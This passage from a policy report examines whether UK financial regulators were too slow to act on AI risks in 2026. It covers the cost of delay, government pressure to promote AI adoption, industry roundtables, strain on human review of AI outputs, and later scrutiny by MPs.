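The regulators can't refute the committee's charge just by showing that they studied AI, because waiting to see includes watching. Advice to firms is stronger evidence against the charge, since firms can use it to prevent harm before anything goes wrong. Binding action would be the clearest rebuttal, but a regulator shouldn't impose a bad rule just to prove that it isn't waiting.

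Suppose a safeguard would cost firms £20m a year and prevent a type of AI failure that costs customers £200m each time. If there is a 5% chance of that failure each year, the average loss is £10m a year, and the safeguard costs more than it saves. If firms then use AI more widely and the chance rises to 20%, the average loss rises to £40m a year, and going without the safeguard has a net cost of £20m a year. A regulator that learned of the change from a survey held every two years, and then took a year to consult, could be three years late, at an average net cost of £60m.

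So waiting can be the right choice if the regulator would notice the change quickly and could act soon afterwards. The example also leaves out that firms save the £20m while the regulator waits, but customers bear most of the losses. Firms therefore have good reason to be less concerned about waiting than their customers are.

The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI only every two years. Between surveys, they have other sources of information, including routine supervision and meetings with traders and investors they don't regulate. But Breeden didn't say what evidence would make action "justified". The Bank could have said, for instance, that it would consider new safeguards if a third of large banks let AI agents approve payments. Without such a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a regulator is waiting for a good reason or repeatedly putting off a decision.

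In spring 2026, the authorities were very quick to start talking to banks about a new AI threat. In the week the committee published the replies, large UK banks were already in talks with regulators about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that had found software flaws dating back decades. But the authorities will not test the banks together against this threat until the 2027 cyber exercise. They already had cyber exercises they could adapt, but they have no similar exercise for finding out whether lenders' models wrongly refuse certain groups of people.

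The FCA's guidance is a clearer case of delay. Breeden wrote that respondents to the 2022 discussion paper had suggested that "live guidance or best practice could be helpful". The regulators published a summary of those responses in October 2023. The AI Update only partly met this need in 2024, and the FCA did not publish its examples of good and poor practice until October 2026. It did not need new evidence of harm to publish them, because firms had already told it that examples would be useful.

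### Pressure to speed up

While the committee was telling the regulators to do more about the risks, ministers were asking them to help firms adopt AI. Hillier reminded the FCA's witnesses that the Prime Minister wanted the UK "to win the global race" on AI. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament, the Chancellor recognised the "significant economic opportunities" of new technology even in the remit for the FPC, whose main job is to prevent crises.

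On the day Breeden signed her letter to the committee, the Bank and the PRA also replied to three government departments that had asked how they would enable AI innovation. RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) says they promised a detailed plan in the first half of 2026 and yearly updates on AI-driven innovation in the Bank's usual business plan and annual report. In her letter, Breeden did not promise to report each year on harm to customers, though that is mainly the FCA's job. If regulators have to publish their progress on innovation but not on harm, their staff may well focus more on innovation.

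The government has also appointed AI Champions, who encourage firms to adopt AI safely. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February mention the appointment. The Financial Services AI Adoption Plan has much the same purpose. None of this proves that ministers stopped the regulators from acting. A regulator under pressure to regulate AI lightly would probably behave the same way as one that thinks the risks are still small, so the effect of the pressure is hard to measure.

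There is also a reasonable argument that adoption and safety go together. Rigby told the committee that firms would not use AI unless they were confident it was safe. This is probably true of a bank deciding whether to let an AI agent make payments, since the bank could lose its own money. The argument is less convincing for a model that rejects too many good customers, because the bank may never notice the mistake.

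### Did firms want more guidance?

Breeden wrote that the industry had "specifically welcomed" the PRA's approach, and cited three roundtables the Bank held with firms in late 2025. Challenger banks and UK-focused larger banks attended one, the biggest international banks another, and insurers the third. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that the firms generally supported the PRA's framework and saw no need for more detailed guidance or rules. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that they didn't want a separate PRA testing programme and preferred the FCA's.

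The roundtable participants and the firms and lawyers who told the committee they lacked clarity were mostly talking about different things. The roundtables were about the PRA's framework, which mainly aims to keep banks and insurers sound. The complaints to the committee were largely about the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, and the committee asked the FCA, not the PRA, for guidance. A large bank could be happy with the PRA's principles for managing models and still not know what the Consumer Duty requires of its chatbot, though it would have more lawyers than a smaller firm to work that out.

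Some of the industry took the same position. In its *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence* (2025), the trade body UK Finance supported an "innovation-focused" approach "based around guidance and outcomes" and led by existing regulators. This is an argument against a new AI regulator or an AI rulebook, but not against guidance.

The roundtables are also poor evidence on whether customers are safe. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), the Bank of England held them to understand what was holding back firms' adoption of AI, in line with its secondary objective of supporting growth. The FCA and the Treasury sent observers, but the participants came from regulated firms, which are likely to say no when a regulator asks whether they need more rules.

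The firms supported the PRA's framework but warned that some of the controls it relies on were weakening. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reports that participants described traditional ways of validating and controlling models as under strain. Generative AI and agents were moving into firms' core processes, and it was getting harder to rely on a person to check the results. For example, an employee who can check 50 AI-written letters in a day can't check 5,000. Breeden acknowledged in her letter that firms would need to improve their risk management as they used more complex AI. The firms' warning is a reason to examine these controls before something fails.

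### What did the report change?

Several things that happened after January 2026 would have happened without the committee's report, including the Mills Review, the Bank's current system-wide exercise and the fourth AI survey, which was due that year. The new models that appeared in the spring did more than the MPs to prompt the work on cyber-attacks.

The designations also had earlier causes. Rigby already expected some designations in November 2025, and the Bank wrote in December that preparations were advancing. If the first four took the usual six months or so, the Treasury must have started work around the time the report came out. The inquiry may have had more influence than the report, because Hillier had been pressing the Treasury about designations since October.

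The FCA's examples are the change most likely to have resulted from the report. In its reply to the committee, the FCA agreed to publish them. Mills also asked for clearer guidance, but only in July, after the FCA had started collecting cases from firms. Firms had been asking for so long that the FCA might eventually have published something similar anyway, but the committee probably made it happen sooner.

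### What the MPs did next

Hillier reacted differently to each reply in April. She thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over designations. Her distinction was fair, because the Bank had plans for AI scenarios and simulations, while the Treasury could only say that it was still gathering evidence. She cited Mythos as a reason for the authorities to be more proactive, and said her committee would continue to monitor the situation closely.

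The committee questioned the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, on 15 July, nine days after the Mills Review came out. The summary in Beyond the Vote's *Work of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists five main findings from that session, all about car loan compensation, the firms that handle such claims, or payments. That focus was understandable, because millions of people were waiting for car loan money, while few can point to a loss caused by AI.

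AI came up again on 13 October, six days before the FCA published its examples. Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) calls AI agents "a priority" in its subheading, but its title indicates that the main subjects were the FCA's treatment of whistleblowers and its dealings with Palantir, an American data company.

Changes of minister made it harder to hold the Treasury to its promises. In November 2025, Hillier had welcomed Rigby as the third Economic Secretary in just over a year and a half and hoped she would stay longer than the others. Rachel Blake had the job by July, but Rigby was back by 1 September. Labour MP Callum Anderson congratulated her on her return when he opened a Commons debate on the future of financial services. He wanted to make "a positive case" for the sector, and the first challenge he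 raised was how to get pension funds to invest more in British companies, according to Hansard's *UK Financial Services* (2026).

Another committee of MPs has since gone further than the Treasury Committee. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the most capable AI models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Among other gaps, it identified no legal power to get access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop dangerous systems. The report covers AI safety in general, but a right to examine models would also help financial regulators, because they don't directly oversee companies such as OpenAI.
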